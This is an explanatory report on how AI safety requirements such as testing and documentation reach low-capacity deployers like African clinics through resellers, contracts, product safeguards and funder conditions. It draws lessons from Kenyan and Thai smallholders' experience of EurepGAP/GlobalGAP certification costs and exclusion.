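# How AI safety requirements travel down supply chains to low-capacity deployers

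## The chain from AI developer to deployer, and three possible outcomes

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that make, sell, adapt and use an AI system. It runs from chip makers and cloud companies, through the developers of large models, to the software firms, businesses and public bodies that use those models. Governments and large customers have begun to attach safety requirements to AI, such as duties to test a model, document its limits or report accidents. These fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and on the large organisations that buy AI services. Many users of AI belong to neither group, including clinics, lenders and local agencies, some of them in countries where no public body supervises AI. A requirement written in Washington or Brussels may reach these users, cause them to lose access, or push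 them towards products that it does not cover. Vegetable growers, garment factories and banks in poor countries have already experienced similar effects from richer countries' safety rules.

### From developer to clinic

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call an organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's work with AI, and call the recipient "downstream". Starting from 36 model providers, they used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They acknowledge that their coverage is densest around the large developers. Public documents also leave out private deals, so the map will miss links such as a small clinic's arrangement with a software firm.

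In a hypothetical chain of four parties, a frontier developer trains a language model and offers it over the internet. A cloud reseller sells access to the model in a region where the developer has no office. A local software firm buys that access and adds the model to a record-keeping program, where it checks what a health worker types and warns of likely mistakes. A district clinic pays the software firm a monthly fee. The clinic has no contract with the developer, and the developer may not know that the clinic exists. The country has a health ministry but no AI regulator. A small lender that uses the same model to read loan applications would have the same place in the chain as the clinic.

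Both halves of this chain exist in practice. In October 2026 Cassava Technologies became an authorised reseller of Anthropic's Claude models to African organisations through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. A customer who buys this way has two companies, Cassava and Amazon, between itself and Anthropic. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in Nairobi, is an example of the lower half. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the clinics' record system sends notes, without patient identifiers, to an OpenAI model during each visit. The tool, AI Consult, returns a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must open a red one before continuing. OpenAI credits Penda with building the tool, while Muriuki (2025), in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*, credits Easy Clinic, the firm whose record system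 the tool runs in. A law that puts different duties on builders and users would have to settle this small disagreement.

The clinic in the example is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as any person, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority" (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). The clinic is also a low-capacity deployer because, however careful it may be, it lacks the money, staff or documents to show that it meets a safety requirement. Kapur and Rosenberg (2026), in *Closing the Adoption Gap*, describe AI in the Global South as arriving amid scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions, so the clinic can expect little help from its government either.

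Knowledge is also poorly distributed along the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that deployers are often less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they will do with the system but may not know about failures that someone earlier in the chain has already found.

### Reach, exclusion and fragmentation

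Suppose a new rule requires anyone who offers an AI health tool to have it tested on local patients every year and to keep the results.

In one outcome, reach, the clinic meets the requirement, or another party in the chain meets it on the clinic's behalf, and the clinic keeps the tool. Reach can be shallow, because meeting a requirement does not always make the tool safe. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, certifies procedures and documents, not the behaviour of any system. A clinic could hold the certificate and still use a tool that misreads its patients.

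Another outcome is exclusion, where the clinic loses access. The software firm may drop customers it cannot vouch for, or raise its price beyond what a district clinic can pay. Exclusion is already familiar in the food trade. Food Security Portal's *Food safety standards double edged sword* warns that failure to comply can mean complete exclusion from rich-country markets.

The remaining outcome is fragmentation, in which the clinic moves to a separate market where the requirement does not apply. The obvious alternative in AI is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with an open model and a free chatbot, gained significant ground in markets that traditional providers had long underserved. The clinic may not even need a new reseller. Six days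 before its Claude announcement, the same African company, Cassava Technologies, said in *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* that it would host open models on its own machines and sell access to them. It also promised security controls for AI agents on those machines, so a clinic that moves beyond one requirement may still have some protection.

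All three outcomes can occur in one country at the same time. A hospital group in the capital might comply while some district clinics change models and others go back to paper.

### Four routes down the chain

Law is the most visible route. The AI Act applies to deployers established or located in the EU, so the district clinic falls outside that provision. Any influence on the clinic would have to come through the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules abroad because firms apply them everywhere or other countries copy them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a dispute about whether firms will apply AI rules everywhere. One view is that a developer can sell an identical model in every market and supply the full EU documentation only to European customers, at little extra cost. The other is that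 the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market costs too much. Both sides may be right about different requirements, in which case the clinic would receive any changes to the model but not a risk assessment supplied only to European customers.

When other governments copy AI safety rules, the burden can fall on small users such as the clinic. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and the duties that did apply fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms.

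A second route is the flow-down clause, a contract term by which a large buyer obliges a supplier to meet a requirement and pass it on to its own suppliers. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, has written one for language models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June 2026 draft covered developers, operators, integrators and service providers who might have no contract with the government. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, a contractor could satisfy that draft by either passing the terms on or collecting attestations from the other firms. The GSA issued the clause in the autumn, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives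 19 October as the effective date.

In a contract, "down" means from the buyer towards its suppliers, which in an AI supply chain often means up, towards the developer. The clinic buys AI but doesn't sell it, so such a clause would bind it only if it sold something else to a large buyer, for instance by treating patients under contract to an aid agency. The local software firm is much more exposed because it may want a foreign government or bank as a customer.

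Developers can also build safeguards into the product. This works best with a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and is used over the internet. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a downstream firm uploads its data to the provider, the provider keeps the adapted model on its own infrastructure, and the firm pays according to use. A filter or refusal that the developer installs there operates in the clinic without the clinic having to fill in a form or pay an inspector.

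The weakness of this route is that a tool's safety depends partly on local conditions. An early version of Penda's tool raised alerts when a child's record lacked a blood pressure reading, which Penda does not routinely take for children. Clinicians often ignored red alerts in the first month. Red alerts went unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, and this share fell to 20 percent only after Penda began coaching its staff. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI attributes that result partly to the coaching, which developers cannot build into a model.

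Finally, whoever pays for a project can set conditions on the money. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that a small number of development agencies and foundations fund most of the consequential AI in the Global South, and that no major funder there requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in a decade. Funders can pay for serious tests. The Gates Foundation financed a randomised trial of Penda's tool with more than 9,600 patients, which the University of Birmingham describes in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The tool improved treatment plans and records but made no significant difference to treatment failure within 14 days (2.2 percent with the tool, 2.0 percent without). Requiring such evidence for every tool would be far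 more expensive.

### When a supplier joins

Whichever route a requirement takes, someone has to bear its cost, and a simple break-even condition shows who will. It is easiest to state for a supplier, such as a farmer, who must decide whether to obtain a certificate. The supplier joins the certified market if

(m_c − m_o) × q ≥ (1 − s) × (F/T + r)

The left side is the yearly gain from certification, where m_c is the margin (price less ordinary costs) on each unit in the certified market, m_o is the margin in the next best outlet, and q is the number of units the supplier sells each year. The right side is the yearly cost to the supplier. F is the set-up cost of meeting the standard, T is the number of years over which the supplier spreads it, and r is the yearly upkeep cost, including inspections and records. Others, whether donors, exporters or governments, pay a share s of the cost.

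In this invented example, certification costs $3,000 to set up and lasts three years, and upkeep costs $1,000 a year, so the yearly cost is $2,000 on a farm of any size. The table shows the share of that cost that others must pay before each of three growers will join, when a crate earns 20 cents more in the certified market and when it earns only 10 cents more.

| Crates a year (q) | Gain at 20 cents | Share others must pay | Gain at 10 cents | Share others must pay |
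|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $500 | 75% | $250 | 87.5% |
| 12,000 | $2,400 | none | $1,200 | 40% |
| 50,000 | $10,000 | none | $5,000 | none |

Fixed costs favour the large grower, who would join without help at either price. The smallest would join only with a subsidy. A good alternative outlet weakens a standard, even when the standard and its cost stay the same. Here, a better price elsewhere doubles the break-even volume from 10,000 crates to 20,000, and the middle grower no longer joins. If the other outlet pays as well as the certified one, nobody who bears any of the cost will join.

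The timing of a subsidy matters as well as its size. A donor might pay the whole set-up cost and the first year's upkeep, then leave. At 20 cents a crate, a grower with 7,000 crates gains $1,400 a year, more than the $1,000 of upkeep, so stays certified until the set-up cost is due again. The grower with 2,500 crates gains $500 and drops out when the second year's bill arrives, although both growers would count as successes if certificates were counted in the first year.

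Research on GlobalGAP, a private farm-safety standard set by European retailers, supports parts of this reasoning. *GlobalGAP compliance costs in Ghana's small-scale pineapple farming sector* (2024) finds that smaller farms are much more sensitive than larger ones to increases in capital spending. The condition understates their difficulty because it spreads F over several years, whereas a farmer must find the money at the start. In Peru, Lemeilleur (2013), in *Smallholder Compliance with Private Standard Certification*, found that a few small mango growers complied because exporters supported them, which corresponds to a high s. Growers can also share the cost through group certification, in which many small producers hold one certificate and share a management system. Kersting and Wollni (2012), in *New institutional arrangements and standard adoption*, observe that this can make the standard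 feasible for them.

Whether a supplier takes part depends on the buyer's decision as well as the supplier's own calculation. *The Participation of Smallholder Farmers* (Henson, Jaffee and Masakure, 2013) treats smallholders' inclusion as the result of exporters' procurement decisions, and concludes that smallholders can and do compete under exacting food standards. Many exporters combine their own production with purchases from smallholders to spread risk. The condition is therefore necessary for a supplier who has a choice, but not sufficient.

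The terms have different meanings for the clinic because it is a customer. Its q is the number of patient visits, m_c is the value per visit of the compliant tool after fees, and m_o is the value per visit of the best substitute, perhaps an open-weight model. F covers local testing and staff training. Penda receives nearly half a million visits a year, so a $50,000 evaluation would cost it about 10 cents a visit, while a clinic with 10,000 visits a year would pay $5 a visit. T may also be short. Penda's 2025 study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and when the study was published, OpenAI said models had improved rapidly since that version. If each new model needs a new evaluation, the clinic would have to pay the set-up cost again every year or two.

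In Qian and colleagues' model of one AI provider and two competing downstream firms, computing subsidies benefit consumers only when computing and data-preparation costs are low, because the provider and the firms adjust their prices and investment in response. This is a reason for caution about the subsidy s, since the participation condition holds margins fixed and a large subsidy could change them.

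### Why compare AI with farming

Farm standards are a useful comparison because similar people faced a similar problem. Buyers in rich countries set the requirements, small producers under weak regulators had to prove that they met them, and researchers have had two decades to study which producers stayed in the supply chain. This comparison can show that a mechanism has operated and under what conditions, but it cannot prove that the mechanism will operate in AI or show how likely that is. The cases are few and were not chosen at random. The two settings also differ. A farmer sells to the party that sets the standard, while a clinic buys from it, and a developer can change a hosted model for every customer at once, whereas a supermarket cannot change its suppliers' crops that way.

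## Kenyan vegetable growers under EurepGAP, 2003 to 2007

EurepGAP, renamed GlobalGAP in 2007, originated in British food law. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a shop accused of selling unsafe food could defend itself by showing "due diligence", meaning that it had taken all reasonable precautions. A supermarket that knew nothing about how its suppliers grew their beans would have struggled to show this. *What Impact Are EU Supermarket Standards Having on Developing Countries Export* (Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel, 2007) describes how British supermarkets responded with codes of practice for their suppliers. The codes first covered microbes in food, and later pesticides, hygiene and the ability to trace produce back to a farm. The supermarkets' buying conditions placed duties on Kenyan farmers that the Act itself did not.

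### How the standard came to Kenya

A grower who supplied several supermarkets had to satisfy several codes. According to *Impact of EurepGAP on small-scale vegetable growers in Kenya* (Graffham, Karehu and MacGregor, 2007), eleven British and Dutch retailers started work on a single code, EurepGAP, in 1996, and large European growers took an interest because they wanted fewer standards to meet. By September 2006 the scheme had 31 retail members, and 30 of them controlled 85 percent of fresh produce sales in the EU.

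To get a certificate, a farm had to pass an audit by an independent inspection company. It had to meet every "major must" in the standard and 95 percent of the "minor musts", with a month to fix the rest. For a bean grower this usually meant building a field toilet, a place to wash hands and a pesticide store, marking out every plot and keeping records. Farms had to repeat much of the work each year, including training, laboratory tests, an internal inspection and the audit.

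A farm could apply for certification alone or as part of a group. In a group, one organisation took legal responsibility for all the farms, and the auditor visited only a sample, typically the square root of the total number. If one of the sampled farms failed badly enough, the whole group could fail. From September 2005, a group also had to meet all 85 points of a new checklist for its management system, and its staff had to be able to explain to the auditor how a large set of documents fitted together. Few groups of small farmers could do this without help from an exporter or a consultant.

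Kenya exported 46,000 tonnes of fresh produce in 2002, and about half came from small growers, most of whom had roughly an acre. The exporters bought much of it through brokers, kept few records and owed the growers nothing beyond payment for what they collected. They could not keep buying this way once supermarkets wanted to trace each delivery. When a new version of EurepGAP arrived in September 2003, the exporters stopped buying casually for supermarkets and began to sign up groups of growers. Graffham and colleagues date the obligation to comply from January 2004, while *Small-scale producers and standards in agrifood supply chains* (2008), a summary by IIED and NRI, the two British research institutes behind the project, gives January 2005.

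### Six growers in ten

Between May and October 2006, Graffham and colleagues collected figures from 11 of Kenya's 18 major exporters, including the four largest, and interviewed farmers from seven groups on the Mwea irrigation scheme. The exporters had been working with 9,342 small growers when the standard was introduced. By the middle of 2006, 60 percent of these growers had withdrawn or been dropped from the exporters' schemes. Only 1,187 had been certified, and 15 percent of those had since left the EU market because neither they nor their exporter could justify the yearly cost. Most of the uncertified growers still in the schemes were preparing for an audit.

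The totals do not quite agree. The exporters counted 3,937 growers still in their schemes, which is 42 percent of the original number, although Graffham and colleagues give 40 percent. Adding the 5,475 growers who had gone gives 9,412, which is 70 more than the original number. The whole discrepancy comes from one company that reported 500 growers at the start, 170 in 2006 and 400 dropped. It had also taken on two existing groups of 25 growers each, which probably explains most of the excess.

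The number of certified growers is less certain. Asfaw and colleagues, using data from the body that ran EurepGAP, found 267 certified group members in Kenya in June 2006, but a single exporter in the other study reported 750. Neither paper explains the difference. Both figures are small compared with the roughly 12,000 small growers who, according to Asfaw and colleagues, produced vegetables for export.

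One exporter, which had bought peas from 4,000 growers, accounts for 2,000 of the losses. It halved the number because it expected so large a group to be unmanageable. Excluding this company raises the share of growers lost from 59 to 65 percent, so the finding that most growers were lost does not depend on it. Across all the exporters, 54 percent of the lost growers went because they could not pay or because their sales did not justify the expense. The exporters dropped the other 46 percent to reach a manageable number.

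One of the largest exporters lost patience with rising requirements and set a minimum farm size of eight hectares. Its staff pointed to a British supermarket's own standard, which had replaced the £14 cotton overall for people spraying pesticide with a £40 waterproof suit. The suit was designed for someone spraying thousands of litres from a tractor, and it would cost a grower who sprayed 15 litres at a time a tenth of their yearly export income. Another exporter cut its growers from 107 to 33, and those 33 supplied more than all 107 had before because their yields had risen.

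In late 2004, twenty farmers supplying one of the smaller exporters became the first small growers in Kenya to obtain a group certificate, with EU funding. Their uncertified neighbours sold to the same exporters for the same price, and brokers offered more than the group's exporter did, whether or not a farmer was certified. The group's farmers began selling to the brokers. When the funding ended, the exporter could not afford to renew the certificate and stopped buying from small growers. One of the researchers later found that the group's collection shed had been abandoned.

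Exporters often complained of this kind of disloyalty, since they had supplied seed on credit and paid for technical advice. Farmers complained too, and members of one group described a company that sometimes collected 2,000 kilograms of beans, paid for 500 and claimed the rest were rejects, without returning them. This mistrust did more harm under a standard that required both sides to invest for several years than it had when they traded by the day.

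The 60 percent figure does not isolate the effect of EurepGAP. It omits growers who lost a buyer when casual purchasing stopped, because the exporters had no count of the growers they used before 2003. Some growers who left one exporter's scheme joined another's, which would inflate the figure. Export prices were also flat or falling, air freight was getting more expensive and the Kenyan shilling was unstable. Even so, exporters and growers both cited the cost of compliance most often, and the exporters had little motive to invent this reason, since most still valued small growers for the quality of their produce.

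### What compliance cost, and who paid

Preparing 1,978 growers for certification cost at least £2.34 million, or £1,183 each. Growers paid 36 percent of this, exporters 44 percent and donors 20 percent. Upkeep then cost £760 per grower each year, of which growers paid 14 percent, exporters 86 percent and donors nothing. Most growers had a net income of about £200 a year from export vegetables. Donors contributed more than these figures show, because the exporters did not know what donors had spent on foreign consultants or on running their own projects.

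Individual certification cost £8,628 to set up and £5,666 a year to maintain, and Graffham and colleagues judged it uneconomic for farms smaller than eight hectares. Group certification at the largest exporter cost £1,819 per grower to set up and about £1,300 a year to maintain, nearly 80 percent less in both cases. The exporter and donors covered part of this, and each grower paid the remaining £636 at the start and £175 a year.

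The audit was a small part of the cost of a large scheme, making up less than 1 percent of upkeep at the largest exporter, which had 900 growers. Two-thirds of that exporter's upkeep went on a field team of 128 people and its running costs. The team's manager estimated that 70 percent of its work concerned the standard, and would have cut 70 percent of the staff at once if the standard had disappeared. But in a scheme with 18 growers, the audit and laboratory tests made up 82 percent of upkeep, because a small group pays nearly as much for them as a medium-sized one. A cheaper auditor could reduce the cost. AfriCert, a Kenyan firm set up with help from German and British aid, charged one exporter £3,081 for an audit of about 1,000 growers, compared with £10,857 from an international firm.

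The largest exporter's scheme accounts for almost four-fifths of the upkeep costs that Graffham and colleagues recorded, so averages obscure differences between the schemes. The table gives yearly upkeep costs per grower for the seven group schemes where these are known.

| Exporter | Growers | Net income before compliance | Full upkeep | Part the grower paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | £417–1,250 | £1,314 | £175 |
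| 2 | 40 | £970 | £1,377 | £47 |
| 4 | 360 | £98 | £237 | £61 |
| 5 | 33 | £188 | £1,097 | £9 |
| 6 | 182 | £179 | £270 | £1 |
| 7 | 18 | £136 | £565 | £7 |
| 8 | 200 | £1,165 | £140 | £35 |

In six of the seven schemes, upkeep cost more than the growers earned from their export crops, so someone else had to pay, and those payers also had limited budgets. The marketing company that owned Scheme 6, for example, charged a levy of 2.5 pence on each kilogram it sold. The levy raised about £21,000 a year, while the company's share of upkeep was almost £49,000.

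Scheme 8 is the exception because its exporter, with Dutch funding, registered 200 farms as a single farm, with the farmers as its "employees" and the group's chairman as its manager. This removed the need for the group management system and cut the audit from about £5,200 to £1,840, making the certificate the cheapest in Kenya. It also removed many of the checks, so the certificate gave supermarkets the least assurance. The scheme did no water tests and relied on European buyers to test for pesticide residues, although each farmer sprayed their own peas, which carry a high risk of residues. Graffham and colleagues thought this unwise on food-safety grounds.

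Certification could be wasteful as well as expensive. Some groups built central pesticide stores but used them only during audits, because they feared theft and each farmer had just one bottle at a time. One auditor saw a basin outside a field toilet and asked for proof that every worker washed, so the farm started a log for people to sign. Yet the growers generally liked the standard's requirements. They described cleaner farms, lower spending on pesticide and better records, and several groups had begun applying the hygiene lessons at home.

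The project's published figures for upkeep conflict. IIED and NRI's *Costs and benefits of GLOBAPGAP compliance for smallholders*, a short companion paper, gives a total of £175 a year instead of £760, and puts the growers' share at 14 percent. But each grower at the largest exporter paid £175, so the companion paper has probably presented one group's share as the whole cost. Its range of £417 to £1,250 for growers' "turnover" comes from the same exporter, and the main study reports those figures as net income. The £760 figure is the better one to use because the exporter-by-exporter accounts support it.

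### The calculation for one farm

The participation condition compares a grower's yearly gain with the grower's share of the cost of compliance. The income figures do not already deduct that cost, so the comparison does not count it twice. The average farm in Graffham and colleagues' data had a margin of £182 a year, out of which the grower still had to pay £104 towards upkeep. Graffham and colleagues also calculate that the margin falls to nothing if the grower's share of upkeep rises above 25 percent. A quarter of the £760 upkeep is £190, so their calculation works only if the £182 is a figure before compliance costs. The margin also has to cover the unpaid work of the grower's family.

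Graffham and colleagues did not measure what the grower could earn in the next best market, so the table below sets those earnings at zero, the assumption most favourable to certification. It also spreads the set-up cost over five years.

| Who helps the grower | Grower's yearly cost | Left from £182 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £997 | −£815 |
| Donors only | £950 | −£768 |
| Exporter and donors | £189 | −£7 |
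| Exporter and donors, after set-up is paid off | £104 | £78 |

Without the exporter's help, certification is not worthwhile for this farm, even if donors contribute to the set-up. With it, the grower roughly breaks even. Spreading the set-up cost over ten years would leave a surplus of £35 a year, but giving up an alternative crop worth £40 would cancel it. Once the toilet and the store are built, staying in the scheme is worthwhile as long as the exporter keeps paying. The exporter or someone else other than the grower must cover at least 76 percent of upkeep.

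The study's own projections are no more encouraging. They set aside a quarter of the margin for family labour and assume the grower contributes £433 to set-up. The grower would then keep £35 a year after upkeep and need more than twelve years to recover the £433. If a donor paid for the set-up, the investment would look sound from the third year, but a 5 percent annual rise in costs would make it marginal over ten years.

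Donors had paid 40 to 100 percent of set-up costs for smaller exporters, compared with 15 to 28 percent for the large companies. Several of the smaller exporters admitted they could not see how their schemes would continue once the donors left. Graffham and colleagues say that all the failed and failing schemes belonged to smaller companies. That goes a little too far, since one of the largest exporters had dropped 880 of its 1,180 growers, but being large clearly helped.

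The largest exporter had commercial reasons to pay for supporting small growers. They took personal care of their crops, and they bore the loss when the exporter rejected beans or when European demand fell. In effect, the company was hiring land and management without bearing much of the risk of farming. Its support would last as long as this arrangement was worth more than the field team cost. The clinic in the AI example would depend on its software firm in much the same way if an AI requirement cost more each year than the clinic paid in fees.

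### Growers who gained

Asfaw and colleagues studied the growers directly and reached a more favourable result. They followed 439 small export growers in five districts during the 2005/06 season. The study counts the 149 who had begun to comply with EurepGAP as adopters, though only 17 percent of the whole sample held a certificate. Adopters earned a net 12,275 Kenyan shillings per season from export vegetables, nearly four times the 3,155 shillings that the other growers earned.

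The standard did not cause all of that gap. The heads of adopting households averaged 9.4 years of schooling, against 8.2 in the other households. Adopters also owned more farm machinery (14 pieces against eight) and had more livestock and better houses. Ninety-seven percent of them belonged to a growers' group, compared with 68 percent of non-adopters, and they were nearly twice as likely to have used credit. Households with more women were also more likely to adopt, probably because women do most of the planting, weeding and picking. Both groups had about 2.7 acres of land.

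To separate the standard's effect from these advantages, the researchers first estimated how likely each household was to adopt, given its wealth, education, training and access to services. They then estimated the effect of adoption on income, correcting for hidden qualities, such as skill or ambition, that might lead a farmer both to adopt and to earn more. Adoption still raised net income by KSh 5,271 a season (about £38 at the October 2007 exchange rate), a little over half of the original gap.

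The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a plausible range from about KSh 150 to KSh 10,400. The income calculation also leaves out schooling, training and irrigation because it assumes they affect income only by making adoption more likely. But a trained farmer with irrigation would probably grow better beans under any standard, so part of the gain may come from these factors rather than from EurepGAP.

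Even if the estimate is right, it covers less than the exporters' figures do. Net income here means sales minus running costs, which include family labour but not the KSh 30,300 that a typical group member spent on buildings and equipment. Exporters and charities paid for the growers' audits, training and soil tests, so those costs are left out too. *Food-safety standards*, a policy brief by Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel on the same survey, puts these outside costs at KSh 8,390 per grower, or about £60. In Graffham and colleagues' accounts, exporters spent about £656 per grower on upkeep alone. Much of the difference must come from the exporters' field staff, a large item in those accounts that does not appear in the policy brief.

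The two findings are therefore consistent. A grower with some savings and education could gain from the standard while an exporter paid most of the cost, and that exporter could decide the arrangement was unprofitable. A survey of growers in 2005/06 would record the gain but not how many of those growers would still have a buyer two years later.

In the policy brief, the return on a grower's investment also depends heavily on the number of crops. If outsiders paid for audits, training and tests, the yearly return was between 30 and 66 percent. If growers paid for everything, it was 33 percent over five years for a farm that planted three export crops a year, and minus 1 percent for a farm that planted two. Banks charged about 12 percent for a loan at the time. The brief bases these returns on a larger gain than the KSh 5,271 in the earlier paper, but its figures for that gain are inconsistent.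 The text gives KSh 8,727 a season, while the yearly totals imply KSh 7,481. With the earlier estimate, a grower with three crops who paid for the audits and tests would need just over four years to recover the cost of the buildings, before any interest.

The initial outlay for compliance, about KSh 37,000, was roughly 30 percent of an adopter's yearly income from crops, and many growers spread the work over two or three years or borrowed. Graffham and colleagues note that informal lenders, often the only ones available, charged more than 50 percent interest a year. The later journal version, *Investment in compliance with GlobalGAP standards* (Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel, 2009), therefore limits its main conclusion to farmers able to invest. In 2007 the same researchers had warned that a significant share of small growers would probably lose access to the export market.

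The most optimistic account is Mwangi's *Impact of private agrifood standards on smallholder incomes in Kenya*, which reports that more than 2,210 growers of fresh produce had been certified by December 2007, and that both Kenya's vegetable exports and the average export grower's income had risen since 2003. Mwangi was an agronomist on a programme, funded by the United States government, that helped growers become certified, and so had an interest in the result. Exports and average income could also have risen if many of the smallest farms had stopped exporting, because the average goes up when poorer growers leave, and a few large suppliers can replace the volume of many small ones. Mwangi agrees that growers with less than two acres could not afford certification.

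### Where the other growers went

All the growers in the 60 percent kept farming. According to Graffham and colleagues, many sold to exporters who supplied less demanding buyers, such as wholesale markets in Europe, shops and caterers in South Africa, and traders in the Middle East. Others sold to brokers or in local markets. These outlets paid less but required no pesticide store and often paid cash on the spot. A few growers joined another exporter's group and tried again for a certificate.

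A second survey followed up some of them. *Small-scale farmers who withdraw from GLOBALGAP* (Graffham, Cooper and colleagues, 2007) reports interviews with 102 growers who had let their certificates lapse or had never finished the process. Only 45 percent had ever been certified, and none of those had stayed in the scheme for more than three years. Asked why they had left, 39 percent gave no reason, 20 percent said they had failed an audit and 9 percent said it was too expensive. Cost came up more often when the interviewers asked about the standard's disadvantages: 58 percent mentioned the investment, 43 percent the running costs and 41 percent the lack of any improvement in price.

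Of the 102 growers, 83 percent were still growing crops for export and 52 percent now sold through brokers. Most had therefore moved to a separate but worse market instead of losing access. The share of French bean growers who received more than KSh 30 a kilogram fell from 54 percent in the scheme to 20 percent afterwards. The number of growers who drew more than three-quarters of their household income from exports fell from 34 to 9. Sixty-eight percent said they had been better off in the scheme, and 14 percent said they had been worse off.

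These growers also did not return to the position they had held before the standard. Before joining the scheme, 88 of them hired farm workers, compared with 92 while they were in it and 34 after they left. The number who got seed and other supplies through their buyer rose from 59 before the scheme to 80 during it, then fell to 20 afterwards. Counts of certified or dropped growers leave out the farm workers who lost these jobs, though some may have found work on the larger farms that took over production.

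The survey cannot show that losing the certificate caused all this. The interviewers found the growers through three large exporters and the chairmen of farmers' groups, so the sample was not random, and the growers gave earlier prices from memory. The researchers think the break with the exporter mattered more than the loss of the certificate. The two were hard to separate because the best-paying exporters had begun to require certification, though they did not always require it for every delivery. In one case, an exporter dropped a group of snow pea growers but kept buying their peas through brokers, so the growers still supplied the company but no longer got its advice or credit.

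About 28 percent of the growers had found no new source of income by the time of the survey. Others had turned to tomatoes, maize and rice for local buyers, or had started small businesses. They had limited opportunity to export uncertified produce. IIED and NRI estimated that Britain bought £1.71 billion of uncertified fruit and vegetables a year, worth at least £750 million at the port. Small growers in sub-Saharan Africa supplied about £30 million of it, and the institutes warned donors that a large increase in uncertified exports could push prices down sharply. They also expected the market to shrink, because catering companies had started asking for the same standards as the supermarkets.

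## GlobalGAP beyond Kenya: who stayed certified and what happened to trade

Kenya may have been an unusual case, because its exporters had bought from thousands of small growers they barely knew. GlobalGAP spread far beyond the farms that first supplied British and Dutch supermarkets. *Does GlobalGAP certification promote agrifood exports?* (Fiankor, Flachsbarth and colleagues, 2017) reports about 150,000 certified fruit and vegetable growers in 120 countries, farming about 3 million hectares. They average 20 hectares each, about fifty times the acre that most small Kenyan export growers farmed. Certified growers pay a yearly registration fee, charged by product and by hectare, in addition to the cost of meeting the standard.

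### Thai farmers in a donor's programme

Some of the most detailed evidence on small farmers outside Kenya comes from Thailand. In the spring of 2010, Kersting and Wollni surveyed 231 households there, of which 146 had joined a donor's programme to help small farmers obtain GlobalGAP certificates. The other 85 were neighbours who grew the same crops, and none of them had adopted the standard. Of the 355 farmers on the programme's list, 118, or one in three, had adopted it. Fewer than that held certificates at the time, because the count includes farmers who only expected to have one by 2011 and others who had already given theirs up. Of the 17 farmers who explained why they had failed to adopt the standard, nine said the investment was too high, six complained that certified produce fetched no better price, and six had not understood the requirements.

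Every certified group needs a management system, and GlobalGAP expects the group's internal inspector to have a post-school qualification in horticulture, which few small farmers hold. Some Thai groups ran the system themselves, while an exporter or the donor ran it for the others. The kinds of farmers who adopted the standard differed greatly depending on who ran the system.

| Who ran the system | Adopters interviewed | Households with a college graduate | Average farm |
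|---|---|---|---|
| The farmers | 18 | 72% | 11.9 hectares |
| An exporter | 34 | 44% | 3.0 hectares |
| The donor | 45 | 36% | 2.7 hectares |

Kersting and Wollni then estimated how much each factor changed the chance of adoption for an otherwise average farmer in the programme. Compared with a farmer-run system, donor management raised the chance by 88 percentage points and exporter management by 48. Having a college graduate in the household added 63 points, and earlier sales to an exporter or supermarket added 78. The study at one point describes a single donor-run group, so the donor figure may partly reflect something particular to that group.

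An extra hectare of land raised the chance of adoption by only 2 percentage points. Small farms are at less of a disadvantage when someone else pays the fixed costs, and in the Thai programme the donor paid for most of the training and advice, while exporters covered most of the investment in the groups they managed. The result therefore may not contradict the Kenyan evidence that compliance favours large farms.

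One group of 22 asparagus growers received a great deal of this help and still lost its certificate. The growers had certified an average of 0.3 hectares each. Setting up the group cost $1,233 per grower, of which the grower paid $49. The exporter paid 56 percent of the total, the donor 33 percent and a local middleman 7 percent. Upkeep in the first year cost another $602 per grower, of which the grower paid $29.

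Others therefore paid 95 percent of the upkeep, so even a small gain would have been enough to keep a grower in the scheme. The exporter's share came to about $1,760 per certified hectare, which it decided was not worth paying. The outside audit made up 38 percent of the upkeep. Kersting and Wollni think the group might have survived at the lower audit prices that Thai growers paid a few years later, although even a free audit would have left a yearly bill of $376 per grower.

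### After the donor left

Holzapfel and Wollni (2014), in *Is GlobalGAP Certification of Small-Scale Farmers Sustainable?*, studied what happened to Thai farmers after donor support ended. Exporter support and the scale of the farm had the most influence on whether farmers renewed their certificates. Land had mattered little while the programme was running, but it mattered a great deal afterwards. Kersting and Wollni had already heard that most farmers in donor-run groups gave up certification when the donor withdrew, so these groups seem to have been the best way to get farmers certified but a poor way to keep them certified. Across Thailand, the number of GlobalGAP certificates fell from 809 in 2009 to 164 in 2016.

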